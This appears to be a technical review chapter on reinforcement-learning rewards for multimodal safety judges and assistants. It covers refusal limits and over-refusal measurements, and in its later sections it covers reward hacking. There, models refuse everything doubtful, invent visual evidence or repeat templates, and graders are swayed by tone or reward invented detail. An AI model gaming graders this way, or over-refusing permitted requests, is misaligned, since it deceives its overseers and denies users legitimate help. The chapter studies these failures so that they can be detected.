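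In the bleach example, the right verdicts are safe, safe and unsafe. If all four answers in a group refuse, but one wrongly calls the text unsafe while the other three get every verdict right, the rewards are 0.875 for that answer and 1 for each of the others. The wrong answer's advantage is −1.73, the same as for a lone wrong verdict. Once the assistant refuses reliably, the reward therefore mainly trains it to locate the danger correctly. That could be useful in a judge, because a moderator has to act on its output.

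A program detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". The behaviour reward therefore takes little computation, but it handles partial answers badly. If a user asks a harmless question about bleach and the assistant answers it, adding that mixing bleach with acid is unsafe, the program may count the answer as a refusal and give it no behaviour reward. The reward also doesn't measure how useful an answer is.

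Rong and colleagues compared SafeGRPO with SFT on two safety datasets, VLGuard and Think-in-Safety. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter assistant. GPT-4o mini assigned the scores in the safety columns, where higher is safer. Over-refusal is the share of MOSSBench's harmless requests that the assistant refused.

| Training | Attacks (3 tests) | SIUO | Over-refusal | General ability |
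|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| SFT on VLGuard | 97.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
| SFT on Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 88.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO improved safety without making the assistant refuse more harmless requests. It did not noticeably reduce over-refusal either, since the difference of one percentage point on MOSSBench is three of its 300 requests. The gain on SIUO is the best evidence that the assistant learned to notice dangerous combinations. The SIUO scores here measure only safety, so a refusal can score as well as a helpful and careful answer. However, an assistant that had only become more cautious would probably have refused more on MOSSBench too.

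The attack results are less surprising. Two of the three tests use pictures of written instructions, and the training set included 300 pictures of that kind. The third comes from VLGuard, which also supplied training examples.

The SFT assistants learned from different data, so their very high over-refusal does not show that imitation necessarily causes it. They also lost the response format that the general tests require, much as QwenGuard did. Rong and colleagues tested SafeGRPO with only the tag reward and with only the behaviour reward, and both versions were less safe than the full one. They did not test a version that rewards only the verdict on the image and text together, so it is unclear whether the separate verdicts on each help.

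### Setting limits instead of weights

SafeGRPO rewards refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one equally. A developer who wants a different balance would normally change the weights, retrain and measure the result. A poor balance can favor refusal. For example, one reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it.

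*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) starts from the limits an operator would want, which are harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusal of at most 10% of harmless ones. Each request in the training data is labeled as harmful or harmless. A separate language model, the scorer, reads each request and response and estimates the probability $p_h$ that the response gives harmful help, or the probability $p_r$ that it refuses.

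On a harmful request, the reward is

$$r = (1 - p_h) - \lambda_h\, p_h,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda_h$ sets the size of an extra penalty. On a harmless request, the base reward favours useful answers and a second multiplier, $\lambda_r$, penalises refusals. After every training step, each multiplier changes by half the difference between the estimated rate and its limit. If the scorer estimates that 30% of recent responses to harmful requests were harmful, $\lambda_h$ rises by 0.1. If the estimate is 4%, it falls by 0.03, but never below zero. The penalty should therefore grow until the assistant meets the limit, then relax.

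### Why plain GRPO cancels the multiplier

Plain GRPO defeats this method in the same way that it cancelled the unequal error costs for a judge. Suppose all the answers in a group have the same base reward $r_0$, and answer $i$ has a cost $c_i$, so that its reward is $r_i = r_0 - \lambda c_i$. The group's mean reward is $r_0 - \lambda \bar c$, and its standard deviation is $\lambda \sigma_c$, where $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs. The advantage is then

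$$A_i = \frac{(r_0 - \lambda c_i) - (r_0 - \lambda \bar c)}{\lambda \sigma_c} = -\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

The multiplier is gone. With a base reward of 1 and costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1, raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 changes the rewards but none of the advantages:

| Cost | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 10 | Advantage, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
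| 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −1 |

In Han's reward, the base rewards differ, but on harmful requests they depend on the same probability as the penalty. The total there is $1 - (1+\lambda_h)p_h$, so the factor $1+\lambda_h$ cancels in the same way.

Han confirmed this in training. With plain GRPO and the limits in place, $\lambda_h$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the assistant gave harmful responses to 10.2% of the test prompts, compared with 8.9% without the limits.

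If the answers also differ in usefulness, the multiplier does change the advantages, but not quite as intended. Take four answers with usefulness 1, 0, 1 and 0, and costs 0, 0, 1 and 1. At a multiplier of 1, plain GRPO gives the useful harmless answer an advantage of +1.41 and the useless harmless one 0. At a multiplier of 10, the advantages are +1.09 and +0.90. The harmful answers are still only about one unit below zero, but usefulness now adds much less to an answer's advantage.

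Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by standardising each part of the reward separately, as *SafeCap* does, and applying the multipliers afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_{0,i} - \bar r_0}{\sigma_{r_0}} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

In the same example, the useful harmless answer stays 2 units above the useless one at any multiplier, while the penalty for harm grows with $\lambda$. Girgis and colleagues demonstrated the method only on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. Han tested it on refusals, along with a simpler remedy that omits the division.

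### Calibrating the scorer

The multiplier also requires an accurate estimate of how often the assistant causes harm or refuses. Scorers usually rank answers well, which is all GRPO requires within a group, but their average score can be wrong. Han's scorer, a frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave harmless requests an average refusal probability of 0.18, when the labelled rate was 0.02.

If the scorer overestimates the refusal rate by 0.16, a limit of 0.10 is impossible to meet. The multiplier stops changing only when the scorer's average equals the limit, which would require a true refusal rate of 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. In one run, $\lambda_r$ rose to 2.8 even though the assistant was refusing only 2% of harmless requests. The pressure against refusing carried over to harmful requests and weakened the other limit. A scorer that underestimates harm causes the opposite failure. The limit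 appears to be met from the start, so the penalty switches off.

Han's fix uses the scorer's raw probabilities in the base reward, where they rank the answers in a group, and corrected probabilities in the penalty and the estimated rate. To make the correction, Han had another language model label responses from an earlier training run, then fitted a rising step function that converts the scorer's probabilities into the labelled rates. About 200 labels per question reduced the average error to about 0.01. The step function can give answers with different raw scores the same corrected value, so Han leaves the correction out of the base reward. In a test with another scorer, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% when Han corrected the base reward too.

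### What the limits achieved

Han trained a 2-billion-parameter assistant three times with each method. The limits in the table apply to assistants trained with separately standardised rewards. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Harm, all 1,037 attacks | Harm, intent in the image | Harm, HADES | Over-refusal, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, no limits | 8.9 | 10.1 | 28.9 | 1.3 |
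| Limits, raw scorer | 7.6 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits, calibrated scorer | 4.8 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 4.0 |

The calibrated limits roughly halved harm on the 441 attacks that write the harmful request into the picture. They reduced harm slightly more on HADES, a benchmark of optimised attack images not used in training or calibration. Over-refusal rose by less than three requests in 100, to about the untrained assistant's level of 3%. Han also reports that over-refusal never exceeded 2% on a larger set of 400 harmless requests, but most of these appear to come from MSSBench, where the assistants almost never refused. The 100 requests in the table are a harder test, but they come from MOSSBench, which also supplied the harmless training requests, so over-refusal could be higher on other kinds of request.

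A written instruction to decline harmful requests reduced harm nearly as much as the trained limits did. It lowered the untrained assistant's harm rate to 5.0% on the main test and 12.4% on HADES, but the assistant then refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests. The trained limits have the advantage of avoiding this over-refusal.

The limits apply to the scorer's estimates on the training requests, so they do not guarantee a rate in deployment. Han chose harmful requests that the untrained assistant answered inconsistently, because those give GRPO a training signal. The harm rate was about half the 10% limit on the main test and above the limit on HADES. An operator would have to measure the rate on realistic traffic and adjust the limit.

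The absolute rates also depend on the grader. The language model that graded the test read only text and missed 28% of the responses that a human annotator considered harmful. In one pair of runs without the division by the standard deviation, the rate it measured fell from 12.7% to 7.1% when Han added calibration, while the rate measured by a grader that also saw the image fell from 20.8% to 12.6%. The comparison therefore holds under both graders, but the exact figures do not.

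The scorer never sees the image either. This works for attacks written as text in the image because an assistant that complies usually names what it read. It would work less well if a user sent a photograph of the burning building they were in and asked for the elevator, since directions to an elevator look harmless without the photograph.

Developers could train a judge with the same kind of limits, one on missed harm and another on false alarms. They could measure both error rates directly by comparing verdicts with labels, so they would not need a calibrated scorer, though wrong labels would distort the rates. They would still have to stop GRPO from cancelling the multipliers.

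### Asking a question before deciding

Limits on refusal treat a response as either help or a refusal, but some requests need a response between the two. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which studies text-only assistants, notes that reinforcement learning for safety only partly reduces over-refusal and that an assistant may refuse even when a safe and useful answer exists.

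Cai and colleagues train an assistant to ask the user for clarification. In their second version of the bleach example, the user says only "follow the instructions on the labels", which could mean using one product or both. The assistant should ask which. It then helps if the user plans to use one product, but refuses and explains the danger if the user plans to combine them. Their training data include both replies for each of 3,130 ambiguous requests, so the assistant has to base its response on the user's answer. The reward prioritises safety over keeping the conversation short, and it penalises over-refusal.

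The assistant asks when

$$0.5\,E + 0.5\,R \ge 0.65,$$

where $E$ measures its uncertainty and $R$ is an estimate of risk, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues include risk because an assistant can be confident in a dangerous assumption, and a rule based only on uncertainty would miss this. Yet their own rule can miss it too. With the highest possible risk and an uncertainty of 0.2, the total is 0.6, and the assistant does not ask.

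Compared with SRPO, the same team's earlier training method, which did not use questions, the new method raised average safety from 76.2 to 82.8 and reduced over-refusal on MOSSBench from 38.4% to 19.7%. Some of that reduction may come from how MOSSBench is scored. Its official instructions, as Rong and colleagues reproduce them, count a request for confirmation as compliance, so an assistant that asks a question where it used to refuse would score better even if the user still had no answer.

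A question is most useful when the user is unaware of the danger. Someone who intends harm can simply give the harmless reply.

### A judge with four possible actions

The frameworks so far train the assistant itself. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, train a separate judge, JudiAct, to choose how an assistant should proceed. It has four options:

| Action | When it applies |
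|---|---|
| Allow | the assistant can help as usual |
| Warn | help is acceptable with a warning or restriction |
| Review | the decision depends on something the user or a person must first confirm |
| Refuse | the rules prohibit the requested help |

If a user asks for the elevator and the photograph shows flames, the right action is "warn", and the assistant should direct the user to a safe exit. If the user needs a fire extinguisher and the label on the pictured one is illegible, the right action is "review", because the wrong type could be dangerous. JudiAct can also check an answer before the user sees it, in which case a polite refusal of a harmful request gets "allow".

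The training set has 20,126 requests and answers, and its labels are relatively consistent for such fine distinctions. Two annotators chose the same action 85.5% of the time, and other people resolved the disagreements. Some examples form groups of four, like those of Zhang and colleagues, that pair each of two images with each of two requests. In one group, the right response to an image of a frayed lifting sling includes a warning if the user wants to lift a load with it, but not if they want to show it unloaded in a lesson.

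JudiAct first writes three short notes: a fact from the input, a condition that the help depends on, and the rule that applies. It then reads the notes along with the original input and chooses an action. SFT teaches both steps, and reinforcement learning afterwards refines the notes. For each training example, the program keeps two notes fixed and samples two versions of the third. The reward for each version is

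$$Q = V e^{-H}.$$

$V$ is 1 if the note has a valid form and refers to real parts of the input and rules, and 0 otherwise. $H$ is a loss that falls as JudiAct gives more probability to the correct action and to correct labels for individual risks. If one version of the note leads to a loss of 0.5 and the other to 1.2, their rewards are 0.61 and 0.30, and their advantages are +0.31 and −0.31. The advantages are not divided by a standard deviation, so two notes of nearly equal value have little effect on training.

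A note can therefore get a higher reward even if the chosen action stays the same. The loss also penalizes some wrong actions more than others, based on how much each mistake lowers macro-F1 rather than how much harm it could cause. $V$ does not check whether the note is true, so a false note can still get a high reward if it makes the right action more probable. Training at this stage still includes supervised examples of good notes, which should limit this.

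On the team's benchmark, JudiBench, JudiAct scored a macro-F1 of 75.3 for requests and 71.2 for answers, compared with 43.8 and 42.5 for the untrained model. Most of the gain came from "warn" and "review", which the untrained model rarely chose correctly. Reinforcement learning contributed very little, as the scores after SFT alone were 75.2 and 70.7.

Reinforcement learning helped somewhat more with combinations of image and text. The score for recognising risk in the combination rose from 50.5 to 52.7. With JudiAct screening requests, the share of SIUO responses that were both safe and useful rose from 40.7% to 43.7%. But SIUO has only 167 items, and a version of SFT without the loss that compares related examples had already reached 43.1%. The final judge identified the combined risk correctly for all four image-request pairs in only 19 of 60 groups in which the two requests affected risk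 differently for the two images.

The researchers placed several judges in front of the same assistant to see what users would receive. A judge with two verdicts could only pass a request or trigger a fixed refusal. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Judge | Preventing harm (5 tests) | Helping appropriately (4 tests) | SIUO, safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 67.2 | 47.3 |
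| Llama Guard 4 | 80.8 | 68.7 | 41.9 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 85.5 | 67.2 | 38.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 92.7 | 47.8 | 18.6 |
| JudiAct 4B | 86.2 | 69.8 | 43.7 |

GuardReasoner-Omni prevented the most harm but blocked so much that the assistant became much less useful. JudiAct had the best average over all nine tests, 78.9. A 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL with only two verdicts reached 77.5, so the extra actions made a modest difference overall. On SIUO, one of the four tests of appropriate help, every judge lowered the share of responses that were both safe and useful.

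The assistant carried out every "review" by sending the same message, which asked the user to clarify "the relevant circumstances and authorization", and this may have limited JudiAct's performance. A person standing near a fire with an extinguisher whose label is unreadable would not know what to check. JudiAct's note about the missing condition could supply a specific question, such as what type of fire the extinguisher is for, and a reward could then depend on whether the user's reply settles the decision.

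## How models exploit rules and graders

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without doing the intended task any better. To detect it, a developer needs a second measure that is more trustworthy than the reward, such as careful human labels or a strong grader that is too expensive to run on every training answer. If $r$ is the training reward and $o$ is the better measure, reward hacking appears as a rise in $r$ while $o$ stays level or falls.

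*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* describes three forms of reward hacking. A model may refuse everything doubtful because refusals score well. It may invent visual evidence, or name objects without saying anything true about them, to earn a bonus for mentioning the image. Or it may repeat a template that scores well on any input. The models in that study were assistants, but a judge could similarly flag every doubtful image, describe a weapon that isn't there, or end every explanation by saying that the content might offend some viewers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that vision-language models often bypass the image and reason plausibly from invented visual details.

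### Three rewards for the same task

The study trained Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. The researchers started from nine safety benchmarks, but only four had enough examples that passed their filters. A large Qwen model labelled each request as harmless, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference answer. After SFT on 2,439 examples, the researchers trained the models with GRPO on either 649 clear cases or 906 cases, of which 260 were ambiguous.

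The outcome reward depends on the request's label and on whether the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "unable to". The study describes this reward as scoring only the structure of the answer. The keyword reward works the same way with smaller values, but adds a bonus for sharing words with the reference answer. The bonus is $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, so covering a quarter of them earns half the maximum. The table shows both rewards before any bonus.

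| Request | Outcome reward: refuse | Outcome reward: answer | Keyword reward: refuse | Keyword reward: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1.25 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

The evidence reward adds two terms to the keyword reward, both based on a model's list of what is visible in each training image, about 19 items on average. The assistant earns a bonus for using words from this list and loses points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. The check is crude because it only matches words. If the list contains "knife", the word "blade" counts as invented. An answer can also name a man and a knife that are both on the list and still be wrong about whether he is holding it.

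All three rewards also subtract 0.01 for every word, subtract 0.3 from very repetitive answers and add 0.1 to answers longer than five words.

### How much hacking each reward produced

The main measure is the hacking rate, the share of test answers that a reference grader classifies as reward hacking. The grader is Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the assistants. These are the rates in percent.

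| Assistant and test | Outcome reward | Keyword reward | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clear cases | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B, clear cases | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B, clear cases | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B, clear cases | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| 2B, ambiguous cases added | 48.1 | 30.6 | 36.7 |

The last row understates the problem with ambiguous requests because only 182 of the 512 requests in that test are ambiguous. If the rate on the clear requests stayed the same, the rates on the ambiguous ones were about 58%, 40% and 53%. The assistants in that row had also trained on ambiguous cases, so the row does not show the effect of harder test questions alone.

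The grader also scored each answer from 0 to 10 alongside the SFT model's answer to the same request. Under the outcome reward, the 2B assistant's average score fell by 0.98 points while its training reward rose. Even at 32B, 54.9% of answers were worse than the SFT model's. The keyword reward raised the average score at every size, even though 26% to 42% of individual answers got worse.

A second rate counts hacking only among answers that earned a higher training reward than the SFT model's answer. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacking, the reward rose for 60, and 30 of those 60 are hacking. The second rate is 50%, compared with 40% overall and 25% among the answers whose reward did not rise. When the second rate is higher than the overall rate, hacking answers gained reward more often than other answers. The study found this on clear cases under both the outcome and keyword rewards, in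 the 2B and 32B models.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. The second rate alone cannot establish this, because the SFT model may also have failed on the same request. For example, if the SFT model refused a harmless request in 30 words and the trained assistant refuses it in 10, the reward rises and the answer counts as a newly rewarded failure. The drop in paired scores is better evidence than the second rate, but a direct test would count the requests that the SFT model handled well and the trained assistant did not.

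### Why the outcome reward made answers worse

The researchers attribute the damage mainly to refusals. This is clearly right for ambiguous requests, because refusing earns 2 points and answering earns 0.5, even though the reference response is an answer with a safety note. The study shows how much harm such a reward can do, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary rewards go wrong, because this one favours refusal by design.

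The researchers' explanation is less convincing for clear cases. They say the reward encourages over-refusal because the gap between refusing and answering is 6 points for risky requests and 3 for harmless ones. But GRPO largely cancels this difference in size, as it did with unequal penalties for a judge's errors, and refusing a harmless request still lowers the reward.

The penalty of 0.01 per word may have done more harm. If all eight answers to a harmless request are real answers, four of them 10 words long and four 60 words long, the short ones get a reward of 1.5 and the long ones 1.0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right and half wrong. GRPO therefore pushes the assistant to be brief as strongly as it pushes it to answer at all, and the grader gives lower scores to short generic answers. The keyword reward counteracts this pressure, since raising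 the share of reference words from 25% to 50% adds 0.62 points, enough to offset the penalty on 62 extra words. Training again without the length penalty would show how much of the hacking it caused.

### Does visual evidence help?

The evidence reward produced more hacking than the keyword reward at all four model sizes. The researchers conclude that an unreliable check of visual evidence is worse than none, because the assistant can satisfy it by mentioning objects. The differences were 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 answers on a test of 320 requests. Chance is less likely to explain them because they went in the same direction at every size, but all four assistants faced the same requests, so the results are not fully independent.

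The reference grader's instructions also omit invented visual evidence from their list of hacking types, which covers generic answers, needless refusals, short templates and excessive caution. An assistant could therefore stuff its answers with detected objects without raising the hacking rate, or raise the rate for an unrelated reason. The result shows that the evidence reward did not help, but it does not show that assistants learned to fake evidence.

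For comparison, the study replaced the word lists with a model grader that sees the image. Adding this grader to the keyword reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. But that experiment used questions about charts, not safety images. Claims about a chart are easier to check than claims about a stranger's intent, because a chart usually has one correct reading. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the reward grader and the reference grader, so an error it made in both roles could make the training look more successful than it was. A fair comparison would test both kinds of check on the same safety images and measure the results with an unrelated model.

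The other results also depend on that grader. It receives reference answers written by a Qwen model, and the SFT assistant learned to imitate answers from the same source, which may favour the SFT assistant in the paired scores. The scoring prompt also always puts the SFT answer first and labels the answer that came from reinforcement learning, although randomising the order and hiding the labels would have been easy.

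### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

The study also compared three algorithms under a deliberately wrong reward. One exact refusal sentence earns 5 points, any other answer containing "sorry" or "cannot" earns 1, and everything else loses 1. Long answers lose more. The reward doesn't depend on the request's label, so an assistant would score highest by answering every request with that one refusal sentence.

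RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that can set separate clipping limits for raising and lowering an answer's probability. On 500 test requests, the hacking rates were as follows.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2B to 8B |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% |
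| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

After RLOO training, 86.1% of the 8B model's answers to harmless requests were worse than the SFT model's. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, and say its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards.

A small example supports that explanation but also limits the recommendation. If one answer in a group of eight uses the rewarded sentence and the other seven earn −1, GRPO gives the rewarded sentence an advantage of +2.65 and each other answer −0.38, while RLOO gives +6 and −0.86. The ratio is the same, but RLOO's advantages are 2.3 times as large. With an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, a lone correct answer would get +2.65 from GRPO and only +1 from RLOO. RLOO's poor result may therefore come partly from the size of this reward, and dividing every reward by 6 might change the ranking.

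GRPO also learned the faulty reward more slowly. Every algorithm would eventually reach the same template if unconstrained, so a lower hacking rate after two passes through the data may only mean that training had not gone as far. Slower learning limits the harm from a faulty reward, but it also makes training with a correct reward take longer. The explanation for DAPO's improvement with size is also uncertain. The researchers credit its separate clipping limits, but the settings they list include only one limit, 0.2.

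For a safety judge, removing loopholes in the reward matters more than the choice of algorithm. A reward for matching the label has few loopholes if the labels are correct, because calling a harmless image "unsafe" gets no reward however the judge words its verdict. The risk of exploitation returns when a developer also rewards explanations and has a model grade them.

### How well model graders recognise unsafe responses

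In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) compared model graders with human raters on safety images. They collected about 400 responses from five assistants to Japanese requests whose danger depends on the image, such as asking whether to jump in front of "this" with a picture of a train. Two native speakers rated each response from 1 to 5, and a third settled disagreements. Ratings of 1 and 2 counted as unsafe. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then graded the same responses with and without the image, and with and without a human-edited reference answer.

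| Grader | Image | Reference answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | no | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | yes | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | no | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | yes | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | yes | no | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | no | no | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | no | yes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

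Without a reference answer, both graders missed at least two thirds of the unsafe responses. An assistant trained against either one would be rewarded for most of its unsafe responses as if they were safe. With a reference answer, GPT-4o caught more of them, but 70% of the responses it flagged were safe. Many of these safe responses were short refusals, which GPT-4o marked down because they were less detailed than the reference. An assistant trained against GPT-4o with the reference answer would learn to write longer refusals.

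Noe and colleagues conclude that seeing the image helps in every setting, but the evidence is weak because only about 40 of the responses were unsafe. For Gemini without a reference answer, the difference in recall between 0.32 and 0.28 is about two responses. With the reference, Gemini's recall was slightly higher when it could not see the image. The reference answer clearly made a larger difference than the image. It raised agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (like Fleiss' kappa, but for two raters), from 0.20–0.30 to 0.45–0.55. The two human raters reached 0.68 with each other.

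*EviSafe* (2026) reports much better agreement from a grader that never sees the image. The grader, GPT-5.4, receives a reference annotation of each scene that includes the relevant evidence and the correct decision. In a blinded check of 200 records, it agreed with people on 92.5% of decisions (kappa 0.89) and 84.3% of evidence details (kappa 0.78). A text-only grader can work well if someone has already written down what the image shows. *SafeCap*'s caption grader had no reference annotation and could not detect a false caption. Annotating training images is expensive, but it may be a better use of money than a larger grader.

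If a reward measures only safety, a model can also score well with template responses. In the same Japanese test, people rated 7.5% of the responses from LLM-JP-4-VL, a Japanese open model, as unsafe, compared with 10% for Qwen3-VL, so a reward for avoiding unsafe responses would rank LLM-JP-4-VL higher. But LLM-JP-4-VL often just said "no", and only 5% of its responses were both safe and useful, compared with 47.5% for Qwen3-VL.

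A response can also look safe when the assistant has misread the image. Noe and colleagues examined 38 responses in which an assistant had clearly misidentified what the picture showed. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, four were safe and useful, and nine were unsafe. A reward based only on safety would therefore accept 29 of the 38.

### Errors that graders share with the models they grade

A grader may approve the same mistakes that the model in training makes, particularly if both come from the same model family. In the study by Noe and colleagues, GPT-4o scored GPT-5's responses 0.85 points higher on average than people did. The researchers call this self-preference, but Gemini overrated GPT-5's responses by 0.90, and GPT-4o overrated Gemini's by 0.71. Both graders seem to favour the two commercial assistants, perhaps for their polished writing, and any extra bias towards their own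 family is small.

A second grader helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first grader's. If two graders each approve 20% of false explanations, both will approve the same false explanation only 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if their mistakes are identical. Wang and colleagues found that the three judges they used to label requests and responses for SafeAtlas-VL, including GuardReasoner-VL, often reached different verdicts, so their errors did not fully overlap. For images, they kept a label only if GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 agreed. Agreement between two models from one developer is weaker evidence, since the models may have learned to make the same mistakes. Shared errors are also a concern for TCG-RL, which uses its visual evidence score both in the reward and as the main test.

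### Wording that sways a grader

Graders can also respond to wording that has no bearing on safety. The clearest measurements come from text. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model responses in different styles without changing their meaning. A storytelling style raised the share of unsafe responses that three safety graders missed, by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. Bullet points slightly improved accuracy. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that an apologetic tone, which the refusal template also uses, swayed most graders more than length or an appeal to authority did. It also found that graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to sway.

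Newer tests find smaller effects. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) wrapped 600 replies in nine kinds of added text and gave them to eight graders. Most graders hardly changed their verdicts. On the vulnerable graders, changing only the tone flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts, several times as many as changed when the same test was repeated. The graders also disagreed about which assistant was safest.

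A 2% effect hardly matters when a grader evaluates a finished model, but it can matter more in training, where the model tries many wordings and GRPO reinforces those that score higher. If all the answers in a group have the same verdict and equally good explanations, a grader that scores apologies slightly higher can determine every answer's advantage. None of these studies trained a model against the graders, so how much the effect would grow is unknown.

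### Graders that barely use the image

The image given to a grader may have little or no effect on its score. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders, which chose the better of two answers to general questions about images. Removing the image lowered each model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

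The graders mostly chose the more informative answer. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the picture did not show the name, and the other made up a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The grader chose the answer with the made-up name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

On that benchmark, people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of cases. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower on these cases than on the others. Since its overall accuracy was 66.5%, it was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and about 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Length explains only part of this bias, because the gap was still 44.6 points after Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long.

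These figures come from general questions and older models, so they may not apply to safety images or newer graders. But the same bias would likely appear in a reward for explanations. If one explanation correctly says that an object is too blurred to identify and another confidently calls it a gun, a grader that prefers information would reward the second explanation.

Training a grader on human preferences does not necessarily fix this. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained graders on three sets of preferred and rejected answers about images. The graders averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from the set they were trained on, and removing the image lowered this by only 2.8 points. Their accuracy fell to 68.1% on examples from the other sets.

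One of the sets contains bad answers made by inserting false details into good ones, which often added descriptions that the question had not asked for. The grader learned to penalise extra description, so it scored 100% on that set but as low as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on another. A grader like this would reward vague explanations, whereas the graders that Zou and colleagues tested would reward invented detail. A developer has to find out which bias a particular grader has before using it in a reward.

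### Comparing the reward with an independent score

The best-supported way to catch reward hacking is to track the training reward alongside an independent measure. In the chart experiment of *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows a more extreme case. A vision-language grader gave a simulated robot increasing rewards for finishing a nut-assembly task, but the simulator, which recorded what actually happened, never registered a success.

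*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a weaker check, tracking how many errors its grader finds during training. That number first fell and then levelled off. The paper argues that it would have kept falling if the model had been hiding errors from the grader. But it could also level off once the model had learned to hide the errors that are easy to hide. Only a measure that does not depend on the grader can show which explanation is right.

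Developers of safety judges can do this more easily than developers of assistants, because they can compare verdicts with human labels. The labeled images should come from collections that supplied no training data. Explanations have no ready-made labels to compare against, so they need a separate grader or human readers.

### Other graders and human checks

A grader that took no part in training can show whether an improvement depends on one model's preferences. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) used Llama Guard as a second grader to check its safety training for assistants. Its method had a lower rate of successful attacks than an earlier one in all six comparisons, though the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points in two of them. *SafeCap* tested its captions with a text-only model not used in training, and average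 safety rose from 39.6 to 44.3, probably because the new model was larger. The test shows that another model can use the captions, but not that they are accurate.

Human checks are more independent, but high agreement with them can mislead. In the Japanese test, a grader that called every response safe would have agreed with people almost 90% of the time without catching anything unsafe. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement* reports more than 92% agreement on 1,280 responses, which is hard to interpret without the grader's recall on the unsafe ones.

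It also matters whether the reviewers can see the grader's decision. *SafeCap*'s reviewers saw the grader's labels for 100 responses and agreed with all of them. The reviewers in the *EviSafe* audit worked blind and disagreed with its grader on 7.5% of decisions. Similarly, reviewers who inspected 4,500 SafeAtlas-VL entries found 94.3% correct, but people who labelled examples afresh chose exactly the same safety level only 52.5% of the time. Matching one of five levels is harder than approving an entry, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the 94.3% could hide a lot of disagreement.

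Small audits also miss moderate changes. If 10% of a judge's explanations are faulty, a random sample of 100 will usually show a rate between 4% and 16%. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 15% requires checking nearly 700 explanations from before training and as many from after. A developer who can't check that many should first read the answers whose reward rose most, because hacking is likely to be concentrated there.

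### Paired images and better rewards

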